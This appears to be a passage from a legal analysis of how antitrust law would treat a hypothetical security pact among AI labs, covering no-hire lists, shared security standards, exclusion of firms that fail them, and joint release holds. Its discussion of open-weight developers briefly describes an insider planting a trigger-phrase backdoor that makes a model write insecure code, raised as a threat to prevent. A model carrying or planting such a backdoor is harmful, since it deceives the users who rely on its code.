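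The department has not given up on criminal labour-market cases. McDermott's *DOJ Secures Conviction in a Criminal Antitrust Labor Market Trial* advised companies to check their policies against the *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers*, which the department and the FTC issued in January 2025. In the guidelines, the agencies warn that an agreement not to solicit or hire workers may be a crime, and that even an informal agreement can be illegal. They make no exception for workers who broke security rules. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against issuing the guidelines days before a change of administration, but soon after becoming chairman he set up a task force on labour markets.

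European enforcers have also become stricter. In June 2025, the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included an agreement not to poach each other's employees.

### How hospitals and nuclear plants share records

Hospitals have long had a similar problem, because a surgeon who loses permission to operate in one state can apply for work in another. They also have reason to fear antitrust suits. In Astoria, Oregon, the surgeon Timothy Patrick turned down a partnership at the town's main clinic and opened a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic then helped lead a review of his work at the only hospital in town. Patrick resigned before the hospital could expel him, sued, and won $650,000, which the trial judge trebled. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Oregon's medical review system did not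 protect the doctors from antitrust liability, because no state official supervised their decisions.

While that case was pending, Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. The Act protects hospitals and reviewers from most damages claims, including antitrust claims, if they reasonably believe the action will improve care, make a reasonable effort to find the facts, give the doctor fair notice and a hearing, and reasonably believe the facts justify the action. A hospital can satisfy the hearing requirement by using a panel whose members do not compete economically with the doctor. Such a panel would have excluded Patrick's rivals, and it resolves the main objection in *Blalock*.

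The Act also created the National Practitioner Data Bank, which the federal government runs. Hospitals must report any action that restricts a doctor's clinical privileges for more than 30 days, and any resignation during an investigation. They must check the data bank when a doctor applies and every two years afterwards. The doctor can see and dispute the report. A hospital that receives the report makes its own hiring decision. It may hire the doctor for limited duties or decide that the earlier hospital was wrong.

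Public Citizen, an advocacy group, found in 2009 that even with immunity, nearly half of American hospitals had not reported a single doctor since the data bank opened in 1990. Some avoided the duty to report by keeping suspensions under 30 days. A lab that fears embarrassment or a defamation suit would be tempted to avoid reporting too, so a list of defectors could leave out the most embarrassing cases.

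The nuclear industry's system is closer to insider security. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, a power plant must investigate the background of anyone who will enter its protected areas without an escort. Operators share the results, including denials of access, through an industry database called the Personnel Access Data System. If an operator learns something that casts doubt on a person's reliability, it must correct the record and tell any other plant where that person has access. Anyone denied access has a right to know the grounds, add information, and have an impartial manager review the decision.

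A plant that refuses someone access does not forbid anyone to employ that person, who might still work in an office away from the reactor. The commission does require fixed bans for some conduct, such as at least five years without access after a second failed drug or alcohol test. That is as long as the ban in clause 2, but a public regulator chose the offence and the penalty after inviting comments, and operators must obey the rule. The labs have no comparable rule to support their ban.

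### What a list would have added in two recent cases

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. While still employed at Google, Ding uploaded thousands of pages about its AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account, discussed a senior job with one Chinese technology company, and founded another. Google needed to notice the uploads sooner, because a hiring ban among American labs would not have stopped Ding, who was not looking for a job at any of them.

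The case of Xuechen Li is closer to what clause 2 is meant for. In August 2025, xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, sued Li, a former engineer, claiming that he had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of his xAI shares, and copied confidential files about its Grok models. Within days, a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he no longer had its files. The order protected xAI much as a list would have, but it was limited to the risk, and xAI had to show a judge some evidence first.

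In the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, Congress deliberately limited what federal judges can do in these cases. A court may put conditions on someone's new job to prevent theft, but it may not stop the person from taking a job. The conditions must be based on evidence of threatened theft, not merely on what the person knows. Under clause 2, three companies would impose a penalty that the Act does not let a federal judge impose. A court that considered the case of the dressmakers' private tribunals would probably take this into account.

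A no-hire list might help when a lab would rather keep quiet than sue, but an alert alone would provide most of the benefit because it changes the receiving lab's legal position. A company can be liable for acquiring or using a trade secret if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had stolen it. Once Lab A has warned Lab B about an engineer, Lab B would find it hard to claim it didn't know if Lab A's training code appeared on its servers. Lab B therefore has good reason to refuse the engineer, or to offer a job without access to related work, even if it has promised nothing. A hiring ban adds protection mainly against a lab that knows about the theft and is willing to take the legal risk.

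### Whistleblowers and people who changed jobs

The legal definition of a trade-secret thief is reasonably clear, but "someone who broke a lab's security rules" could cover almost anyone who sent a document outside the company. In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He later said that he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts, and that OpenAI had earlier warned him over a memo to its board about weak security. OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising those concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but under clause 2 OpenAI could have listed him, and two other labs would have had to act on its version of events.

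British construction companies ran a secret list of this kind for years. When the UK's data protection regulator raided the Consulting Association in 2009, it found files on 3,213 workers, which more than 40 companies had used to vet applicants. Some files recorded trade union activity, and others complaints about site safety. The industry wanted to keep out troublemakers and had counted people who reported hazards among them. Workers could not correct files they did not know about.

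American law protects some disclosures. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits frontier labs from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Neither law covers every honest warning, and talking to a journalist is particularly risky. An employee who is unsure whether a disclosure is protected may say nothing if a mistake could bar them from working at three labs.

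People who only change jobs also attract suspicion, because they take their general skills and memories with them. After suing Li, xAI sued OpenAI, pointing to several other employees who had moved there. In February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI itself had encouraged theft or used stolen secrets. A former employer can sincerely believe that a wave of departures is an organised raid and still be unable to support the claim in court. If it controlled a blacklist, it could keep those people from being hired without having to support the claim.

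California has long treated most promises not to work for a competitor as void, under section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, and this has let researchers move quickly between companies. Lab A therefore cannot enforce a contract in which its own engineer promises not to join Lab B for five years. If Lab B instead agreed with Lab A not to hire the engineer for that period, Lab A would have to explain why that agreement should be allowed to have the same effect, even though the engineer never signed it.

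### A safer version of clause 2

The labs could substantially reduce the risk by replacing the hiring ban with a shared record and continuing to jointly exclude people only from their testing facility. A revised clause might read as follows.

- A lab may record a finding only after it has investigated, told the person what the accusation is and heard a reply. The finding must be that the person deliberately stole or sabotaged protected material. Suspicion, resignation, joining a competitor and legally protected disclosures do not count.
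- An independent registrar keeps the records. A lab may ask for one only when it is about to fill a job with access to model weights, and only with the applicant's written consent.
- The applicant receives the same record as the lab and may challenge it before a reviewer who works for none of the labs. Records expire after three years.
- Each lab makes its own hiring decision. It may not tell the other labs what it decided, ask what they decided or complain about their choices.
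- The shared testing facility may refuse entry for up to two years to anyone with a finding that the reviewer has upheld.

The fourth item matters most for antitrust law because it restores the freedom to make hiring decisions independently, which the shipowners gave up in *Anderson*. The 2011 judgment against Google and the others also supports it, because the Department of Justice allowed each company to adopt its own policy of not hiring another firm's employees, as long as it did not ask or pressure others to do the same. Lab B could therefore decide never to hire anyone with a recorded theft, but Lab A could not ask or pressure it to do so.

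The facility rule is still an agreement to exclude people, so the labs would have to defend it as an ancillary restraint. The same judgment bound only the six companies and has expired, but it is a useful guide to what the department once considered narrow enough. For written contracts on joint projects, it required the companies to identify the project, restrict only the employees directly involved, identify those employees, set an end date and sign the document. The facility rule can meet comparable conditions, and an engineer turned away from the facility could still work at any of the labs.

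The consent rule helps labs comply with a California law they might overlook, which prohibits a former employer from using misrepresentation to stop someone from getting work. An employer may truthfully explain a dismissal on request, but explaining it unasked counts as initial evidence of a violation. Consent has limits, since an applicant who refuses will probably not get the job.

The revision gives up some security. Lab B could read a well-documented record of theft and hire the engineer anyway, perhaps for the knowledge that worries Lab A. Lab A would have to rely on trade-secret law, or persuade Congress or a regulator to set the rule, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for power plants. The Schiff-Banks bill would not solve this problem, because its information-sharing clause does not protect boycotts.

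The labs would also have trouble proving that their decisions are independent. If all three turn down every person with a record, an engineer could argue that the labs still have a secret understanding. Under *Twombly*, matching refusals alone are not enough, because any sensible employer might reject a proven thief. But one email in which a security chief asks a rival to "hold the line" could supply the evidence. The labs would be safer if they kept separate written reasons for each decision, and safer still if their decisions sometimes differed, as the finance companies' did in *Burtch*. With only a few names a year, the labs' decisions might not differ for a long time.

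## How courts have treated industry standards and the exclusion of firms that fail them

Under Clause 3 of the example pact, a lab that fails the common security standard loses access to the alerts and the shared testing facility. Competitors in other industries have long written standards together, for products such as boilers and electrical wiring, and courts rarely object to the standards themselves. When courts have objected, the defendants had usually cut off a firm that lacked approval or let one competitor control the decision about another's product.

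### Why most standards are lawful

A common standard lets customers compare suppliers on things they can't check themselves, such as a boiler's safety valve or the access controls at an AI lab that receives a bank's documents. It also makes it harder for a supplier to win business by cutting corners that nobody sees. According to JD Supra, courts apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule when a trade association's standard seems able to benefit customers or competition in this way.

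Even a badly run approval process can be lawful if nobody has to follow its results. In *Consolidated Metal Products, Inc. v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a dispute over sucker rods, the steel rods that connect the pump at the bottom of an oil well to the machinery on the surface. Consolidated had found a cheaper way to make them, in three pieces instead of one. In June 1981 it applied for the mark of the American Petroleum Institute, the only American body that set standards for oilfield equipment. It received the mark in April 1983 and sued seven days later.

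The court ruled for the institute without deciding whether the delay was justified. The institute had given its opinion "without constraining others to follow its recommendations". Oil companies remained free to buy unapproved rods, and Consolidated had sold nearly 12 million feet of them in 1981. The court also saw no sign of a plot against new designs. The specification consisted of engineering measurements, the subcommittee with doubts about Consolidated's rods represented users, and the institute had accepted a different three-piece design at about the same time. The court observed that standards have to exclude something and that the bodies that apply them sometimes make mistakes.

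If courts in California followed this reasoning, a lab that failed a security audit and lost a badge would have a weak antitrust claim, even if the auditor was wrong and some customers left. Alden Abbott, the former FTC general counsel, wants the agencies to take a similarly relaxed view of AI. In his comment to them, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026), he argues that common testing methods and shared cybersecurity expectations ordinarily help competition. He would not protect rules that exclude competitors without a technical or investment-based reason.

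Courts and enforcers also look at how a body makes its decisions. In a 2020 speech, *Ensuring the Proper Application of Antitrust Law to Standards Development*, Alexander Okuliar, then a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, listed the usual safeguards: anyone with an interest can take part, no group dominates, the procedures are in writing, and an impartial body hears appeals. Okuliar called them "central" from an antitrust perspective. The example pact has none of them, since three competitors wrote the standard privately and did not say who would apply it.

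### Refusing a seal, then refusing the gas

The American Gas Association tested gas burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners, a small manufacturer in Illinois, submitted its ceramic burner twice and did not get the seal. It sued the association and ten members, including six competing manufacturers and two local gas companies, claiming its burner was safer and more efficient than some that had passed. It also claimed the tests were not objective, because competitors influenced them. According to the appeals court in *Radiant Burners Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1959), the complaint alleged that some of those competitors had been on the committee that awarded the seal.

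The gas companies, which were legal monopolies in the towns they served, allegedly refused to supply gas for any burner without a seal of approval. Such a burner might otherwise have found buyers, but nobody would buy one that they could not light.

In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court revived a manufacturer's suit over an agreement to refuse gas for unapproved burners. Radiant claimed that the approval tests were biased. The lower courts had dismissed the case. The appeals court thought that one manufacturer's loss did not matter to antitrust law unless the public suffered too, and it saw no sign that people were buying fewer burners overall. The Supreme Court held that the alleged agreement belonged to a class of restraints so harmful that Radiant did not have to prove any wider injury. The Court was ruling only on whether the complaint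 could go ahead, so it did not decide whether the tests were biased.

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court based its ruling on the alleged refusal of utilities to supply gas for burners that lacked the American Gas Association's seal. It did not hold that an association must approve every product, or that withholding a seal is a boycott. The Fifth Circuit could therefore side with the American Petroleum Institute in *Consolidated Metal Products* (1988), because the institute had withheld its mark from a manufacturer's oil-well rods but had not stopped anyone from using them.

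For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent to gas is computing power. Google and Microsoft both develop AI models and rent computing power to other companies. Suppose the three labs in the example pact persuaded the main cloud companies to agree that none of them would rent chips to a lab without a security certificate. A start-up that failed the audit could no longer train or run its models, however good they were. It could bring nearly the same complaint as Radiant. If a cloud company decided by itself to rent only to certified labs, there would be no such agreement.

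### Cutting off a broker without explanation

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that traded bonds and unlisted shares. He relied on private telephone lines to larger firms, because a dealer who hears the latest price first gets the best trades. Ten of those larger firms belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, whose rules required members to get its approval for such lines. The Exchange approved them temporarily in 1958. In February 1959, without warning Silver, it ordered its members to disconnect them. Silver wrote, telephoned and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials told him that the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. According to his firms, one soon stopped operating and the other shrank badly.

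In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to Silver's firms, which were not members. The U.S. Supreme Court said that this would ordinarily be illegal per se, as a group boycott that took away "a valuable business service" the firms needed to compete. But the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required the Exchange to police its members, and the Court agreed that this duty might sometimes justify refusing to deal with an outsider. The Exchange still lost, because the Act could not justify cutting someone off without giving reasons or letting him reply. The Court did not consider whether the reasons the Exchange eventually gave were good ones.

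The Court rejected two possible defenses for reasons that apply directly to clause 3. The Exchange's members had not met to discuss Silver, but when they joined, they had agreed to obey its orders, and the Court held that this general promise made the boycott collective. Labs that sign clause 3 likewise agree in advance to cut off any of them that fails. The members were also still willing to trade with Silver by other means, but the Court said this did not help them because they had jointly withheld something important to his business. Labs A and B therefore could not defend themselves just by showing that they still bought cloud services from Lab C.

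The labs have a better legal position than the New York Stock Exchange had in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* in one respect, because *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* later narrowed the per se rule against boycotts and made the lack of a hearing less decisive. But no statute requires the labs to police one another, so they lack the Exchange's main defence.

A hearing is still worth having because it catches mistakes. Lab C may have failed because the auditor tested a system that the lab had already replaced. Lab C could point this out in an afternoon if someone told it what the auditor had found. Justice Stewart, dissenting in *Silver*, worried that some dangers would require action before a hearing could be held, and that a swindler cut off without one could collect treble damages from the Exchange. The majority thought a hearing could be quick enough to protect investors. It also thought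 the Exchange could limit the risk of defamation suits by holding the hearing in private.

If an intruder is active inside Lab C, the other labs could suspend its connection to the testing facility at once, send written reasons the next day and hold a private hearing within a week. The suspension would end automatically if they missed either deadline. Holding the hearing in private would keep the details of Lab C's weaknesses from other attackers.

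### A competitor who interprets the rules

A fair standard can still do harm if a competitor controls its interpretation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a non-profit with more than 90,000 members, publishes a boiler code that 46 American states adopted. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water falls too low, since a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated sales of this device for decades. In early 1971 a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a version that included a short time delay.

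John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter from McDonnell & Miller asking the society whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. The society passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. He warned that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level, although a delayed device would be safe if placed high enough. A society staff member signed the reply without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

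Hydrolevel complained, and in 1972 the society told it that the code did not prohibit time delays. But the customers' doubts persisted. After a newspaper reported the dispute in 1974, the society investigated, did not discover James's part in the letter, and praised him for being forthright. His role came out in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

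In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable even though James and Hardin had not been trying to benefit it. People trusted the reply because of the society's reputation, and the society had let Hardin speak for it "without any meaningful safeguards". The trial court had entered a judgment of more than $7 million against the society, but an appeals court had ordered the amount recalculated. The other two defendants had settled for $725,000 and $75,000. Three dissenting justices thought it unfair to expose a non-profit to ruin over one fraudulent answer when it received at least 20,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone.

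A neutral organisation would therefore not protect the labs unless it was neutral in practice, and the organisation could be liable too. Suppose the pact's standard requires "strong separation" between the people who can read a model's weights and those who can export them. A start-up achieves this with software, while Lab A uses special hardware. A Lab A engineer on the interpretation panel writes an opinion that only hardware counts, so Lab A's product now meets the standard and the start-up's does not, although the wording is unchanged. Lab A's sales team then sends the opinion to the start-up's customers.

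The panel could prevent this by excluding anyone whose employer competes with the company in question, requiring two other people to sign each answer, and publishing the reasoning with security details removed. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers began publishing its interpretations after the lawsuit, and the extra scrutiny led it to correct a few of them. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that nobody had challenged a good-faith interpretation "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations". An honest panel that gives a cautious answer is in a much better position than Hardin was.

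### A packed vote

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), steel companies controlled a standard through its voting rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law, often without changes. The code allowed builders to run wires through steel pipes. Indian Head had begun to sell plastic pipes and asked the association to approve them in the next edition. A professional panel agreed, but the final decision belonged to a majority of the members who attended the 1980 annual meeting.

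Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipes for wiring, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that did not sell electrical products. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. None of the recruits spoke. The association rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390.

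The jury found that Allied Tube had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade, even though nobody had broken the association's rules. It accepted that Allied Tube acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe, and scientists had some reason to fear that plastic would give off toxic fumes in a fire. The jury set Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million before trebling.

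Allied Tube argued that the *Noerr* doctrine protected its conduct as lobbying, since governments would copy the code into law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was not a legislature and some of the people who decided the code's content had money at stake. The Court left in place an award that covered only harm from the code itself, not from laws based on it. It added that an association cannot excuse its members' conduct by adopting rules that lack adequate safeguards.

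Under *Noerr*, AI labs could jointly ask a legislature to require hardware separation. But *Noerr* would not protect the way they wrote a private security standard, even if they hoped Congress or a state would eventually adopt it. If they filled a standards meeting with their own contractors to get the same requirement into the standard, they could owe damages for its effect on customers before any legislature acted.

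Reserving seats for different interests would make it harder to pack a vote. A nine-member board might have three seats for the largest labs, three for smaller developers and three for customers and independent security specialists, with six votes needed to change the standard. The largest labs could not pass a rule that everyone else opposed, however many contractors they signed up. One drawback is that smaller developers might vote against necessary but expensive measures. The board could publish the technical evidence for each proposal so that outsiders could tell whether an expense that members opposed was necessary.

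NSS Labs, which tested security software, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization and several software vendors, claiming that the vendors had agreed to shun testers who did not follow the organisation's standard. The organisation said that a 2004 statute protected it from the per se rule. In June 2019, the Justice Department urged the court not to dismiss the per se claims on that ground, because the organisation might lack the openness and balance that the statute requires (Contreras 2019). The court dismissed the claims for other reasons without settling the point, according to Baron and Larouche (2019), who think the department was right to insist on balance. A security body controlled by three AI labs would invite the same objection.

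### Three strengths of standard

In a footnote to *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that joint efforts to enforce a standard, rather than just agree on one, "face more rigorous antitrust scrutiny". Labs can choose how much to enforce a standard. They could publish it and let each lab decide whether to follow it, hire an independent auditor to certify the labs that do, or cut off the labs that don't.

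| Strength of standard | What a lab loses if it falls short | Closest cases | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published and voluntary | Nothing directly, though critics may notice | *Allied Tube*, if someone rigs the vote | Low with a fair process |
| Certified by an independent auditor | A certificate that customers may value | *Consolidated Metal*; *Hydrolevel*, if a competitor influences the result | Low, but higher if customers cannot realistically buy without the certificate |
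| Enforced by cutting off access | Something that the other labs jointly control | *Radiant Burners*; *Silver* | Moderate if the lab can replace what it loses, high if it can't |

A voluntary standard can still be powerful. In *Allied Tube*, many insurers would not cover a building that did not meet the electrical code, and private certification laboratories normally would not list a product that fell outside it. If a hospital, a bank and an insurer each independently decide to buy only from certified AI labs, they are not boycotting anyone. But their decisions make certification more valuable, which increases the damage a biased auditor could do. A lab that pays the auditor should therefore not be able to dismiss it for failing that lab or passing a competitor.

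Clause 3 is the strongest version because a lab that fails the standard loses both the alerts and the facility. How risky this is depends on whether the lab could find substitutes. It could still buy threat reports from security companies, although it would miss warnings about attacks specific to frontier models. Losing the facility might mean a few weeks' delay if commercial testers offer similar work, but it could be much worse if the facility runs the only test that large customers accept as proof that a model is safe to deploy. Three labs that controlled such a facility would have the same kind of power as the gas companies, even if they built it for good reasons.

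In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), a group of railroads had bought the bridges, ferry and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St Louis. The Supreme Court let them keep the combined system on condition that they admit other railroads on reasonable terms. A judge could likewise leave the testing facility intact and order the three labs to open it to others. That would cost the labs less than treble damages but end their control over who may use it.

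The labs' best justification is that a careless member could endanger the others. If the facility stores Lab A's unreleased weights, Lab A has good reason to keep out a lab whose staff accounts are easy to steal. This is a stronger argument than the one for a hiring ban across all three companies, because the exclusion applies where the danger is. By the same reasoning, the labs would need to explain how each requirement protects what they share. Lab C's poor control over its own training servers, for example, does not necessarily make it dangerous to let two of its researchers use a locked room at the facility.

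Withholding the alerts is harder to justify, because a lab with poor security may need them most. If Labs A and B learn that someone is using a flaw in common software to steal weights, keeping quiet punishes Lab C and helps the thief. A court could reasonably ask how that silence serves security. The labs could keep sending a lab that fails the standard basic warnings and ways to block current attacks, while withholding only details that would be dangerous if leaked, such as an unrepaired flaw in Lab A's own systems.

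Clause 3 also needs a rule for newcomers, which the example pact lacks. Suppose Lab D passes the audit and offers to pay its share of the facility's costs, but the labs tell it that membership is closed. They could not defend the exclusion on security grounds, because Lab D has met their own test. Limited capacity might justify making Lab D wait a month for a testing slot, but not refusing it permanently.

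### Whether Project Glasswing was a boycott

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos to selected companies, also left firms out. Singh warns that a court could see it as a concerted refusal to deal, or group boycott, and that it could be illegal per se. Google could use the model to repair its browser while smaller browser makers waited. The security company CrowdStrike was included, but many of its smaller competitors were not. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also left out, and Singh says it is unclear how anyone decided which companies counted as critical.

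These advantages could matter commercially, but a section 1 claim depends first on who agreed to what. A company may normally choose its own customers, as the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). Anthropic had developed the model and could have kept it to itself. Singh calls the exclusion of outsiders a collective decision, but cites no evidence that Google, CrowdStrike or any other partner helped choose who was left out. If Anthropic chose the partners alone, the arrangement looks much less like a boycott.

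Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers Anthropic's agreements with its partners, but courts are more lenient towards agreements between a supplier and its customer than towards agreements between competitors. In *Business Electronics Corp. v. Sharp Electronics Corp.* (1988), Sharp dropped a Houston dealer after another dealer, Hartwell, complained about the first dealer's low prices. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not illegal per se unless Sharp and Hartwell had also agreed on prices. By that reasoning, a browser maker that Anthropic left out would probably have to prove harm to competition under the rule of reason.

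That would be difficult. The partners were repairing software that many other companies and their customers also use, so some of the benefit reached outsiders. The head start was also fairly short, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use in June 2026, about two months after it restricted Mythos. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so an excluded security company might still have been at a disadvantage, but it was no longer shut out completely.

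Google develops its own frontier models, so it is Anthropic's competitor as well as its partner, and several members compete with one another, so different facts could change the answer. If two browser makers had told Anthropic that they would join only if it kept out a third, their agreement would be a boycott among competitors, carried out by Anthropic. The appliance shop in *Klor's* made a similar allegation, that a larger neighbouring store had used suppliers to cut it off. Emails about who should be admitted would therefore matter more than the number of members.

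Singh also fears that the partners' best practices could become standards that other companies must meet to compete. This would bring Glasswing much closer to clause 3. If the partners only exchange advice about repairing software, a small company outside the group loses little except the advice. If they then agree to buy only from suppliers that follow it, the small company could lose its customers over rules it had no part in writing. Singh recommends that the Justice Department examine the arrangement through a business review, in which it could check that partners use the model only for security and not to improve their commercial products.

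The boycott criticism applies more strongly to Clause 3 than to Glasswing, because Labs A, B and C are direct competitors and have promised one another in writing to cut off a lab that fails. They cannot say that each chose its own partners. Lab A could say this if it alone owned the testing facility and set the conditions for using it. There would then be no agreement among competitors about access, but Lab A might refuse entry to a competitor for commercial reasons, and the others would have to trust it with their models.

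### Standards that only large labs can afford

A security standard can exclude a start-up without mentioning start-ups. Suppose it requires every member to own its data centre, employ guards around the clock and keep a team of 40 people monitoring for intruders. A lab with thousands of employees may do all this already. A 60-person start-up that rents its computing power would have to buy a building and nearly double its staff, even if its cloud supplier already employs the guards and runs most of the monitoring.

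High cost alone does not make the standard illegal. Good security may be expensive, and a lab whose weights would be very dangerous in the wrong hands should not be held to a weaker standard just because it is small. The labs are vulnerable at the last step of the rule of reason, where the start-up can propose a less restrictive way to get the same protection. For example, the standard could test whether one employee acting alone can copy the weights. Lab A could pass with its own guarded building and the start-up with a well-protected cloud service. If the labs still insist on ownership, they need a technical reason.

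The labs could also match the requirements to each model's capabilities. A small model that writes shipping labels needs less protection than one that can design cyberattacks. If a start-up plans a much more capable model, it can move to stricter requirements before training begins. The labs could keep audit fees in proportion to revenue and share monitoring software at cost. These measures would help security as well as competition, since a start-up that finds the standard impossible to meet will probably ignore it.

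Open-weight developers, such as the French company Mistral, raise a different problem. They publish the weights of some of their models for anyone to download, so no amount of spending would let them meet a rule that weights must never leave a secure server. Under a literal version of clause 3, they would fail every audit of a published model and permanently lose the alerts and the facility. Their models are often a cheap alternative to the three labs' models, so a plaintiff's lawyer would ask whether the rule's real purpose was to exclude them.

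A standard against insider theft need not cover weights the developer has already released. It could still cover the months before release. An insider who secretly changed the model in those months, for example so that it wrote insecure code whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, could harm everyone who later downloaded it. The standard could reasonably require an open-weight developer to prevent such sabotage and to protect whatever other labs share with it. The developer could then use the testing facility on the same terms as everyone else and remain free to release its own model afterwards.

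Publishing a sufficiently dangerous model may be worse than having one stolen, as the three labs might object, because stealing a model takes effort. But that is an argument for stopping a competitor from releasing a product, and the labs could not settle it by calling publication a security failure.

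## Whether safety can justify an agreement that slows or limits products

Under clause 4 of the example pact, when one lab fails a security check, all three withhold new models from customers until that lab has repaired the fault. A plaintiff would call this an output restriction, which is ordinarily illegal per se, whatever the labs' reasons. Persuading the judge to apply the rule of reason instead would help less than the labs might expect, because the Supreme Court does not let firms defend a restriction by arguing that competition makes their product dangerous.

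### The engineers who would not bid

The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price. A client had to choose an engineer first, mainly on reputation, and could discuss the fee only afterwards. If they could not agree, the client could try another engineer, but could not collect prices from several and compare them. The society said the ban protected the public because an engineer who won a job with a very low bid might skimp on the design of a bridge, for example, and put lives at risk.

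In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held the society's ban on competitive bidding illegal without deciding whether such bidding endangered the public, as the society claimed. In passing the Sherman Act, Congress had already decided that competition leads to better goods and services as well as lower prices, so judges cannot reopen the question for one industry. The Court, as quoted by Felstead, called the society's defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

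The Court did not think public safety changed the answer. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also hurt people if manufacturers make them badly, and exempting every dangerous product would amount to repealing the Act. The labs would have trouble defending clause 4 without repeating the society's argument. They would say that a lab in a hurry to launch neglects security, so all three need relief from the pressure to launch, just as the engineers said they needed relief from the pressure to bid low.

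The opinion does allow rules that make competition work better. The Court's example was *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), about a grain exchange that stopped its members from changing the price of certain grain between the end of one day's session and the start of the next. The rule moved more trading into open sessions, where everyone could see the prices. The Court also said the engineers could ask the trial judge to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Such a rule would have helped clients choose.

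AI labs could use that room to give customers information they cannot get themselves. A hospital that buys access to a model, for example, cannot see whether an insider has tampered with it. The labs could agree to tell customers about any security failure that affects a model they use, or not to advertise a model as audited before the auditor has finished. Under the second rule, a lab that did not want to wait could still release its model without the label, and customers could decide whether the audit mattered to them. Clause 4 keeps the new models from customers, so it gives them neither information nor a choice.

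### Dentists and football

Eight years later, a group of dentists tried a similar defence. Dental insurers in Indiana asked for patients' X-rays to check whether a treatment was necessary and whether a cheaper one would do. The dentists formed a federation whose members refused to send the X-rays. Its members numbered fewer than 100 but included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. The federation argued that nobody can diagnose a patient from an X-ray alone, so insurers might refuse to pay for care that people needed.

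In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the dentists' argument. The Court read it as a claim that customers would make dangerous choices if they got the information they wanted, the same argument the engineers had made. The dentists also had little evidence that insurers who saw X-rays made worse decisions.

Two other parts of the opinion bear on clause 4. The dentists said state law already prohibited insurers from reviewing X-rays this way, but the Court replied that competitors may not collude to stop a practice even if it is unlawful. Labs therefore could not defend a joint hold-back by pointing out that the failed lab had broken a security law. The Court also treated an agreement not to compete on the service itself as no better than an agreement not to compete on price. Under that reasoning, three labs that delayed better models could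 still harm competition even if they kept their prices unchanged.

*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) dealt with output more directly. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, later the defendant in *Alston*, limited how many football games could be televised and how often each team could appear. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued because they wanted to sell more of their games. The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high" (quoted in Felstead).

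The Court nevertheless applied the rule of reason, because sports teams need common rules. The association still lost because its plan raised prices and reduced the number of televised games, and the association could not show that the limits made college football a better product. It also argued that televised games would draw spectators away from stadiums. The Court cited the engineers' case and answered that an association cannot protect one product by suppressing a more attractive one.

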